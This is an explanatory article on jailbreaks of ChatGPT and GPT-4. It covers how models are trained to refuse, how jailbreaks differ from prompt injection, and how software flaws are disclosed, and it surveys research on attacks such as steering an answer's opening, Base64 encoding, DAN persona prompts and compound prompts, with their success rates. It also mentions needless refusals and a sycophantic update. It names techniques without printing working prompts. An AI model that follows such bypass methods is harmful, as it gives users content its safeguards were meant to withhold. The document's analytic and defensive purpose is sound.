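# Jailbreaks of ChatGPT and GPT-4: the kinds of prompt attack and how they are disclosed

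## What a ChatGPT jailbreak is, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the US company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing and then produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI trains these models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime, and users have looked for ways around the refusals since ChatGPT's early months. An input that gets around a refusal is called a jailbreak. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to install software that the manufacturer did not allow.

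People who find jailbreaks have borrowed many of their practices from software security, where the finder of a flaw usually tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. How well these practices work for jailbreaks depends on what a jailbreak is and on the assumptions behind the practices.

### The models behind ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed the model underneath it many times. It launched with GPT-3.5. Paying subscribers got GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, while free users stayed on GPT-3.5. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles images and sound as well as text and was also available to free users. In December 2024 it added o1, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

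OpenAI retired GPT-4 in two stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April* reported that OpenAI planned to replace it with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, and TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* later confirmed the removal. Developers could still use GPT-4 through the API, the interface by which other programs send requests to a model. OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, lists API shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the original March 2023 version and 23 October 2026 for the later versions, including GPT-4 Turbo. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among the models awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with removal on schedule.

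| Model | Entered ChatGPT | Left ChatGPT | End of API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | July 2024 | October 2026 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | due January 2027 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | due December 2026 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | still in use | none announced |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | still in use | none announced |

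Even these dates are not exact. Business customers, for example, could use GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It has also been harder to tell which model answered a given question since GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5's defining feature as automatic routing, which sent some requests to a quick answer and others to deeper reasoning.

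OpenAI now offers its models in four tiers, called Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, from least to most capable. On 23 November 2026 it began to bring GPT-6.2 to ordinary chats, but only on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) describes the model as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ordinary chats. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* reports that users of the free plan and of Go, a cheaper paid plan, remain on GPT-6 Luna.

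So a claim that someone has "jailbroken ChatGPT" means little without a date and a model name. Outsiders also can no longer rerun the old GPT-4 experiments in the ordinary way. OpenAI says it may offer some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but that is a commercial arrangement few academic groups are likely to have.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token, a unit of text roughly the size of a word. The model learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any passage plausibly, including passages that explain how to do harm, because the data contain such passages. Pretraining does not teach the model to answer questions or to decline them.

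Instruction tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked the model's alternative answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Over several rounds, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

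Safety training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to refuse or limit harmful answers, using examples and rankings that favour declining dangerous requests. It makes refusals more likely but does not guarantee them. At its release, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for restricted content, a large improvement, but some requests still got through. Safety training also does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 before release, got suggestions for assassinating named people from a version that had not yet had this training. Researchers trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is competing objectives, where the model's tendency to follow instructions or continue a text outweighs its tendency to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model understands a kind of input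 that its safety training did not cover.

OpenAI has changed how it wants its models to refuse requests since GPT-4. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in September 2025 it rewrote the part of its Model Spec on refusals, replacing the old style with "safe completion". The Model Spec is the public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. A model trained this way tries to give whatever help it can within the limits, where an older one would have refused. Reasoning may also help models resist jailbreaks. According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the long chain of intermediate text helps OpenAI's newer models follow safety rules and withstand attempts to get around them.

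### The layers around the model

The trained refusal is one of several protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment of the model itself, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), blocking safeguards, and monitoring. Sandboxes mostly concern models that act on computers. Someone typing into ChatGPT is more likely to encounter the layers described below.

The system prompt is text that OpenAI, or a developer who builds on the API, places before the conversation. It sets the tone, describes the available tools and may add rules. OpenAI can change it without retraining the model, and did so in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 more conversational. Because the system prompt may conflict with the user's instructions, OpenAI also trains its models to rank instructions by source. Since September 2025, the order has been root, system, developer, user, guideline.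 Nothing in a conversation may override a root rule. In these terms, a jailbreak lets a user get past a root rule.

The model learns that ranking in training. It receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text with markers between the parts, with no separate check like the one an operating system makes on a user's permissions before opening a file. The ranking can therefore fail in the same ways as the refusals.

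Safety classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. OpenAI trained an early one on violent and sexual text labeled by outsourced workers in Kenya, who were paid $1.32 to $2 an hour. Classifiers can be replaced without changing the chat models, as when OpenAI withdrew its older text-moderation models from the API in October 2025 and pointed developers to a newer family. To attack a system with classifiers, someone has to get an answer out of the model and also get it past the screen.

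Other measures apply after the model has answered. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it because, it says, automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The company can also close accounts, as it did in October 2025 with some that it suspected of links to the Chinese government. Closing an account makes repeated attempts harder, but it leaves the model unchanged, so anyone else can still try the same prompt.

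Because of these layers, a jailbreak's success rate against GPT-4 in a test through the API could well differ from its rate in ChatGPT. A researcher using the API chooses the system prompt and may not encounter all the filters that apply to ordinary ChatGPT users.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The input can be a single message, a long conversation, a picture or a string of characters that a program found by search. A model-level jailbreak exploits the model's learned behaviour rather than an error in the surrounding software. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. It worries developers more than a lucky phrasing that unlocks one answer, because the person who finds it can pass it on to people with no skill.

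A jailbreak comes from the user's input, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants text that makes a model act against its user or operator. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden a line in it that tells the model to send the user's private files elsewhere. The user made an innocent request and is the victim. The forbidden act need not involve dangerous knowledge. ChatGPT became more exposed to prompt injection as it gained tools, including web browsing and plugins in March 2023 and an agent that operates a virtual computer in July 2025. OpenAI tests for the two problems separately. The contents of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card, or safety document, that accompanies those two models, list jailbreaks and prompt injection under separate headings. A single attack can still involve both if the planted text uses a jailbreak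 technique.

A flaw in the ChatGPT product is different from a jailbreak. In March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later reported that it had also exposed some users' names, email addresses, payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The bug was in ordinary code, which engineers could find and correct. It did not involve a clever prompt or a fault in the model's behavior.

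Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new examples, can also remove refusals. It changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input. OpenAI controls fine-tuning of the models it keeps on its own servers and is phasing it out. It stopped new organisations from starting fine-tuning jobs in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from doing so in January 2027. It can't control fine-tuning of its open-weight models, such as the two it released in August 2025, because anyone can download and retrain them.

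A model may also give a harmful answer without being attacked. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update out of concern that it was affirming users' doubts and encouraging impulsive behaviour. Patronus AI, a company that tests models, reported in March 2024 that GPT-4 responded to 44% of prompts asking for copyrighted text, some of which simply asked for the first passage of a named novel. Failures like these may be more common than jailbreaks, and for some users they matter more. But they result from gaps or poor judgement in the training, not from someone defeating a safeguard.

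The definition is harder to apply when the refusal was itself a mistake. Suppose a nurse asks at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous, which the leaflet in the packet also explains, and the model declines. She rephrases and gets her answer. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a jailbreak, because the training did in some sense teach the model to refuse her. It makes more sense to judge by the policy the developer meant the training to enforce. By that standard, her rephrasing corrected an error and was not a jailbreak, although it might be one if it also got the model to provide something the policy forbids.

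GeekWeek reports that needless refusals of legitimate requests rose slightly with GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT. The line between allowed and refused requests also moves between versions. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance slip, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. What counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on the policy in force at the time.

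The opposite difficulty is an answer that looks harmful but is useless. A model may stop refusing and confidently set out numbered steps that are vague or wrong. GPT-4 was prone to making up plausible answers on harmless subjects, and there is no reason to expect it to be more reliable on dangerous ones. Whether such an answer counts as a jailbreak depends on why the request was forbidden. If the refusal was meant to withhold working instructions, the answer doesn't count, because the user hasn't obtained them. The lost refusal is still worth a developer's attention, because a more capable model with the same weakness might fill in the steps correctly. If the text itself is the harm, as with a threat or racist abuse, the jailbreak has succeeded whether or not the text is accurate.

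### How a software flaw goes from private report to public notice

Software flaws are now normally handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. This practice is a compromise that followed a long argument. Some researchers wanted to publish every flaw immediately, arguing that companies ignored private reports and that users had a right to know about the danger. Companies replied that immediate publication gave criminals a way to attack before anyone could install a fix.

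Dana, a security researcher, is testing a file-storage server from a company called Ferncliff. She notices that the server sends any file to anyone who requests it by number, without checking who they are. She confirms this using only files that belong to her own two test accounts, because opening a stranger's files could be a crime. Opening them could also void her protection under Ferncliff's safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within set rules.

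She writes to the company's security address with the version number and the exact steps, and explains what an attacker could do. A few days later an engineer follows the steps, gets the same result and traces it to a missing check in the code. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw secret while Ferncliff repairs it. Ninety days is a common limit, which Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. The deadline protects users, because without one a company could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely and still hold the researcher to the embargo.

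During the embargo, Ferncliff obtains a CVE identifier. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. Each identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. MITRE no longer assigns all the identifiers itself, and many software companies may assign them for their own products. The shared identifier lets a customer see that a news report, a scanning tool's result and Ferncliff's notice all concern the same flaw. Flaws that a company could fix independently of each other usually get separate identifiers.

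Ferncliff also works out a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many notices still use, the basic score for a flaw like Dana's is the sum of two parts. One reflects how easy the attack is. Hers works over a network (a factor of 0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no action by a victim (0.85):

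8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The other part reflects the damage. An attacker can read everything but cannot alter files or shut the server down, so only the loss of confidentiality counts, at 0.56:

6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is a little over 7.48, which the system rounds up to 7.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and those from 9.0 are "critical". If the attacker had needed an ordinary account, the third factor would have been 0.62 instead of 0.85, and the score would have been 6.5, or "medium". Version 4.0, from 2023, asks similar questions but looks up combinations of answers in a table instead of using this formula. Neither version's basic score estimates how likely an attack is.

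Some companies also use their own severity ratings. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack*, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them high severity and began releasing fixes.

A researcher's reward often depends on the severity of the flaw. Ferncliff has a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope, and it pays more for a high rating than for a medium one. A report on something outside the scope may earn nothing, and the safe harbour may not cover it. OpenAI has had a bounty programme since 2023.

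If Ferncliff had never replied, or if the missing check had been in a shared component that thirty other companies, all unknown to Dana, build into their products, she could have turned to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It dates from 1988, when a self-spreading program known as the Morris worm disabled a sizeable part of the early internet and there was no central place to organise a response. CERT/CC finds the right contacts, passes the report to every affected company and tries to get them all to publish on the same day, because the first company to publish exposes the customers of the rest. It can't force a company to fix a flaw, but it can publish the flaw itself. Its policy is to do so 45 days after it first contacts the company, whether or not a patch exists, except in unusual cases.

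In Dana's case, the patch is ready on day 70. Ferncliff releases it with a public advisory, a short notice that lists the CVE identifier, the score, the affected versions and the fixed version, and credits Dana by name. She holds back her full technical account for another month. Attackers can work out what changed by comparing the old and new code, but she doesn't want to make that easier while customers are still updating. She then repeats her original steps against the new version and gets an error message, though servers without the patch still return the files.

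## Why safety training can be bypassed

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* (2023), a few months after GPT-4's release, that jailbreaks follow from how developers train models and are not just unrelated slips. They identified two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and designed attacks around them. Researchers still often explain jailbreaks this way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, sorts attacks by these two categories.

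### Competing objectives

The objectives of pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training can compete, though they rarely conflict in ordinary use. An attacker can make them conflict by writing a request that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text.

Part of the conflict is in the quantity that training tries to maximise. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training method they take as the basis for GPT-4's. Its objective had roughly this form:

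reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Developers include the last two because a model trained on the reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score highly. But these two terms also discourage refusal wherever refusing would be an unnatural way to continue. The developer sets the balance between these aims by choosing the weights β and γ.

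Wei and colleagues illustrate the weakness with an attack that tells the model to begin its answer agreeably. The model complies because the instruction is harmless by itself, and training penalised refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, the model is unlikely to refuse, because people who begin a text that way seldom go on to decline, so it continues with the forbidden answer. Another attack discourages the model from using the usual wording of refusals, which makes it more likely to start with something else.

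### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization is a gap between the inputs a model can process and those its safety training covered. It arises because pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does. A model learns many languages, file formats and codes from the internet and can follow instructions written in them, but it may not refuse harmful requests written the same way.

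The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard encoding that represents data as plain text. GPT-4 had apparently seen enough Base64 in pretraining to read an encoded request and act on it. Its safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural, which meant the model had never learned to refuse encoded requests. Wei and colleagues could only infer this, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

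The two weaknesses need different remedies. A developer that knows about a gap in coverage can close it by adding training examples. Adding examples doesn't remove a conflict between objectives, although it may change which objective the model usually follows.

### The experiment on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude

Wei and colleagues tested the explanation in late April and early May 2023 on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude v1.3 from the rival US company Anthropic. They had access only through the companies' APIs, so they could not look inside the models.

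The researchers used two sets of harmful requests. The curated set had 32, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 from Anthropic's testing. The models should have been likely to refuse these, since the companies had used such examples to inform their safety training. For the larger set, the researchers had GPT-4 generate 500 requests, using the curated ones as examples. They removed near-duplicates, which left 338, and then dropped any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without an attack, which left 317.

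The researchers judged every answer by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and on the topic of the original request. They recorded refusals separately and labelled everything else "unclear", including answers where the model had misunderstood the question. They did not grade accuracy, though they remark that the answers often looked informative. The results therefore measure how often the refusal failed, not quite how often an attacker got usable help.

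The table gives the attack success rate for some of the 30 methods on the curated set. This rate is the share of forbidden requests for which an attack gets an answer judged harmful.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Steering the opening of the answer | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Discouraging the language of refusal | 25% | 16% | 28% |
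| Encoding | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Public role-play prompt that worked best on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Combination that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so 22% and 25% differ by a single request. The large differences are more informative. Simple methods failed on most requests, while the best combination got GPT-4 to answer 30 of the 32.

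Wei and colleagues also altered their attacks to test whether the proposed weakness explained their success. When they replaced the agreeable opening in one attack with a neutral greeting, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the instructions that discouraged refusals in another, its rate fell from 25% to zero. Adding text to the prompt was therefore not enough to overcome the refusal.

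On the larger set, the best combination succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4 and 87% of requests to Claude. Wei and colleagues say in the version of their paper presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that they tried out their attacks on the curated requests while developing them, so the results on those requests could overstate how well the attacks work. The larger set reduces this concern but does not remove it, because GPT-4 wrote that set in imitation of the curated requests.

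Some of the strongest attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not understand the disguised input. Its answers were "unclear" for 91% of the encoded requests and 97% of the requests that used the best combination of attacks. It also failed a harmless test question in the same disguises, so its safety training does not explain these results. It did worse than GPT-4 against plain role play, which it could follow.

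### Whether larger models would solve the problem

Wei and colleagues concluded that bigger models and more data will not by themselves stop jailbreaks. They reasoned that competing objectives come from the training objective and not from a model's size, so a larger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict. As evidence, they noted that the same principles of attack worked on both GPT-3 and GPT-4, though the wording sometimes had to change.

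This premise is plausible, but a conflict between objectives does not determine which one the model follows. One public role-play prompt succeeded on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none to GPT-4. Claude resisted three of the four public role-play prompts completely and the fourth on 91% of requests. Developers can evidently make a model much more resistant to an attack they know about. GPT-4 had more safety training than GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as greater capability, so its improvement doesn't show that scale helps.

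Better evidence of the conflict came from open models, which outsiders can inspect. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two such models of about 7 billion parameters, using an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and found a few that supported refusal and a few others that supported continuation. In one of the models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 16% of requests in one test set. Strengthening three refusal heads cut this to 4.4%, and strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

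These interventions are stronger evidence than the behaviour of a closed model, because researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the effect. But they have limits. Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by whether removing them made the attack more or less successful, so the opposite effect from strengthening them is not very surprising. They also cut off each answer after 32 tokens, and the models are smaller and older than those in ChatGPT.

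Another premise of the argument against relying on scale is that capabilities spread to new kinds of input more readily than refusals do. The evidence is that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read encoded requests, while GPT-4 could read them and answered some. As models learn more skills, safety training may be missing in more places, and attackers can combine those skills in a rapidly growing number of ways.

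Two models are weak evidence for a trend, particularly when they differ in more than size. Still, later work supports the claim that refusals trained on some kinds of prompt can fail to generalize to others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished prompt did not protect a model against other kinds, most of which became more effective as attacks.

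There is also evidence that better training can narrow the gap. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. This strongly reduced jailbreaks of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but made the model somewhat less helpful. The result is consistent with Wei and colleagues' claim that scale alone would not be enough, but it counts against the stronger reading that training cannot prevent jailbreaks. Resistance does not always rise with each release, as OpenAI found when it had to adjust GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries.

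### Whether a safeguard must be as capable as the model

From the same results, Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The argument has three premises:

1. An attacker can make use of any skill the model has.
2. A safeguard that lacks the skill cannot recognise a harmful request or answer that depends on it.
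3. Nobody can reliably predict which skills the next model will have.

If all three are true, a weaker safeguard will always leave gaps, and a developer won't know where they are.

The experiment supports the claim about attackers' use of skills. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude to disguise requests, and the models sometimes devised systematic codes without further help. This makes attacks easier, but a developer could use the same ability to find gaps before release and train against them. Unpredictable skills are therefore a serious problem for developers who rely on a fixed list of known disguises, but less so for those who keep searching for new ones.

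Wei and colleagues' claim about weaker safeguards is harder to defend as a general rule, because a few lines of ordinary code can decode a standard encoding without a language model. A filter could also block any input it cannot read. This would annoy some legitimate users, such as programmers who work with encoded data, but a service might accept that. The claim is easier to defend for disguises that no simple program can undo, such as an indirect description that takes wide knowledge to understand.

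In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish prompts hiding harmful instructions from innocent ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. A model that runs long enough will solve the puzzle and find the instruction, but a much faster filter can't solve it, so the prompt passes as innocent.

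The proof concerns models that Ball and colleagues constructed for it, and they acknowledge that such a model's behaviour may be contrived. It does not establish that every filter on ChatGPT must fail. It also assumes that the filter lets innocent prompts through, so it does not apply to a service that accepts many false alarms.

Ball and colleagues also showed that a filter on a model's answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard to detect. Matching the model's capability may therefore not be enough, and may sometimes be unnecessary. Wei and colleagues' argument for parity is a good warning against relying on a filter that uses little computation, but they did not show that parity is a general requirement.

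### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

In a complementary explanation, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. If something gets the model past those tokens without a refusal, the rest of the answer is likely to be much like that of a model without safety training.

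The reason is easiest to see in the probability of a harmful answer, which is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safety training has a 70% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 90% chance of continuing once it has started. It gives the full harmful answer 63% of the time. Safety training could reduce the chance of starting to 0.1% without changing the chance of continuing. The model would then comply in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary tests and look very safe, but an attacker who got it to start would still get the full answer 90% of the time.

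Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, comparing versions from before and after safety training. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers supplied a refusal as the opening words for the Llama without safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. That model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its benefit just by making the model start one.

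The researchers then compared the trained and untrained versions token by token along harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers fixed the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens fixed, the rate was 57.0%.

The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse partway through, so the training data has no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one.

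Later papers offer mathematical explanations for the pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to training losses that add up over a sequence and give early tokens a stronger signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives it from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once the model has written a few words of refusal, the rest follows easily, so training has little left to correct.

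Qi and colleagues also tested their explanation by trying to remove the weakness. They trained the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests, paired with answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When the first five tokens of an answer were fixed to be harmful, the attack's success rate dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of an attack that automatically searches for a disruptive string of characters dropped from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. The model's score for general usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The smaller improvement against the automated attack suggests that shallow safety training was only part of the problem, and Qi and colleagues caution that attackers may adapt.

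The weakness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment.

This account fits with competing objectives. It explains why steering the opening of a response can be enough, since safety training does little to counter the model's tendency to continue fluently after that. It helps less with mismatched generalization, because it does not explain why an encoded request fails to trigger a refusal in the first place. It is also uncertain how far the account applied to GPT-4, because Qi and colleagues needed a model's internal probabilities from before and after safety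 training, and OpenAI never released these for GPT-4.

### Compound attacks on a newer open model

In April 2026, Shida, Imai and Kansa returned to mismatched generalization in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, testing gpt-oss-20b, one of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source and to reason about safety before answering, neither of which was part of the 2023 experiment.

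Shida and colleagues combined three familiar prompt elements. They wrote 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, and judged the answers with both automatic and human evaluation.

| Elements used | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| A and B | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| B and C | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| A and C | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
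| A, B and C | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The researchers interpret the rise from 14.3% to 71.4% as evidence that safety training had prepared the model for each element but not for combinations. They also propose that making several demands at once overloads the reasoning the model uses to keep its instructions in order.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because each is a share of the seven categories, although Shida and colleagues define the success rate as a share of answers. They do not say how many of a category's ten prompts had to succeed for it to count. If one was enough, as few as 5 of the 70 answers might have been harmful. The results also show no gain from adding B to A and C.

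A more basic gap is that they report no results for B or C alone. C might produce most of the effect, in which case the model was never well defended against C and the combination adds little. Testing each element separately matters because combining attacks can raise the success rate without any special interaction between them. In one 2023 test, Wei and colleagues combined three methods that separately worked on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4. If those successes were unrelated, at least one of the three would work on roughly 60% of requests. The combination worked on 56%.

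The idea of overload is also untested. Shida and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's reasoning went to safety, or compare their prompts with equally demanding ones that lacked the suspect elements. The model may simply have given more weight to detailed instructions than to refusal, which would be a case of competing objectives. The study suggests that combined attacks remained a problem for a model with newer kinds of safety training, but it does not establish why.

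### What the accounts leave unexplained

Neither account predicts well which attack will work on which model. Wei and colleagues tested two role-play prompts from the same website that relied on much the same weakness. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 75% of requests with one and to none with the other. The successful prompt can be called a case of competing objectives afterwards, but the theory gives no way to measure the strength of each objective beforehand. This is also why it is unclear how to classify the compound attacks.

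The accounts also do little to explain why models detect harm and answer anyway. Mismatched generalization suggests that a disguise keeps the trained caution from applying at all. Yet *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes detecting harm and refusing as separable inside a model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that signs of recognition grow stronger deep into a harmful answer and show clearly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Safety training may therefore have a shallow effect on the words a model produces, while the model's internal recognition of harm runs much deeper. It is still unclear why that recognition so often fails to stop the answer.

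Reasoning models now answer many ChatGPT requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that these models sometimes identify a risk but override that assessment later in their reasoning. Gaps in safety training coverage cannot easily explain this, because the model had identified the risk. A shallow refusal doesn't fully explain it either, because the assessment and its reversal both happen before the final answer begins.

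## Single prompts written by hand: personas, stories, persuasion, rare languages and encodings

The first jailbreaks of ChatGPT to spread widely were single messages that users wrote themselves and posted online. Writing one requires no programming or access to the model's internals. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 92 people with varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks. They often succeeded, whether or not they knew much about language models.

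Personas, fictional stories, false authority and persuasion mainly exploit competing objectives, because they all rely on the model's training to cooperate. Rare languages, ciphers and unusual phrasing mainly exploit mismatched generalization, because they put a request in a form that safety training covered poorly. Most of the measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and cover versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o that ChatGPT no longer uses.

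### Personas and claimed special modes

A persona prompt asks the model to play a character who ignores OpenAI's rules, then puts the forbidden request to that character. The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which users were sharing on Reddit by December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Other prompts tell the model that it has a special mode, such as one for developers, in which the rules do not apply. This mode is made up. In both cases the model must either play the part, as the user asked, or refuse.

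*Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), is the largest study of these prompts. They gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by the labels users had given them. To check the labels, three people independently sorted a sample of 400 prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

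Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. DAN and its close variants were the earliest and most widespread group of prompts. Later groups added claims of special modes, false statements about what the model could know, and invented worlds. Some users tried to hide their prompts from OpenAI. Members of one Discord group asked others not to repost its prompts publicly, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

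Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups, on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times with every prompt. That makes 107,250 samples, but only 390 different questions.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked without a jailbreak | 41.0% | 44.2% |
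| Average of the 55 jailbreak prompts | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Most effective prompt | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The second row needs the first for comparison, since both models answered more than 40% of the questions with no jailbreak. They did so because the policy covered subjects that they had barely learned to refuse. GPT-4 answered 97.3% of questions about political lobbying when asked directly but only 91.0% with the jailbreaks, because some personas drew it away from the task. On illegal activity, which GPT-4 did refuse, the prompts raised the rate from 1.3% to 54.4%. The average of 68.5% therefore overstates how often a typical prompt worked on questions like these and hides how much difference the prompts made.

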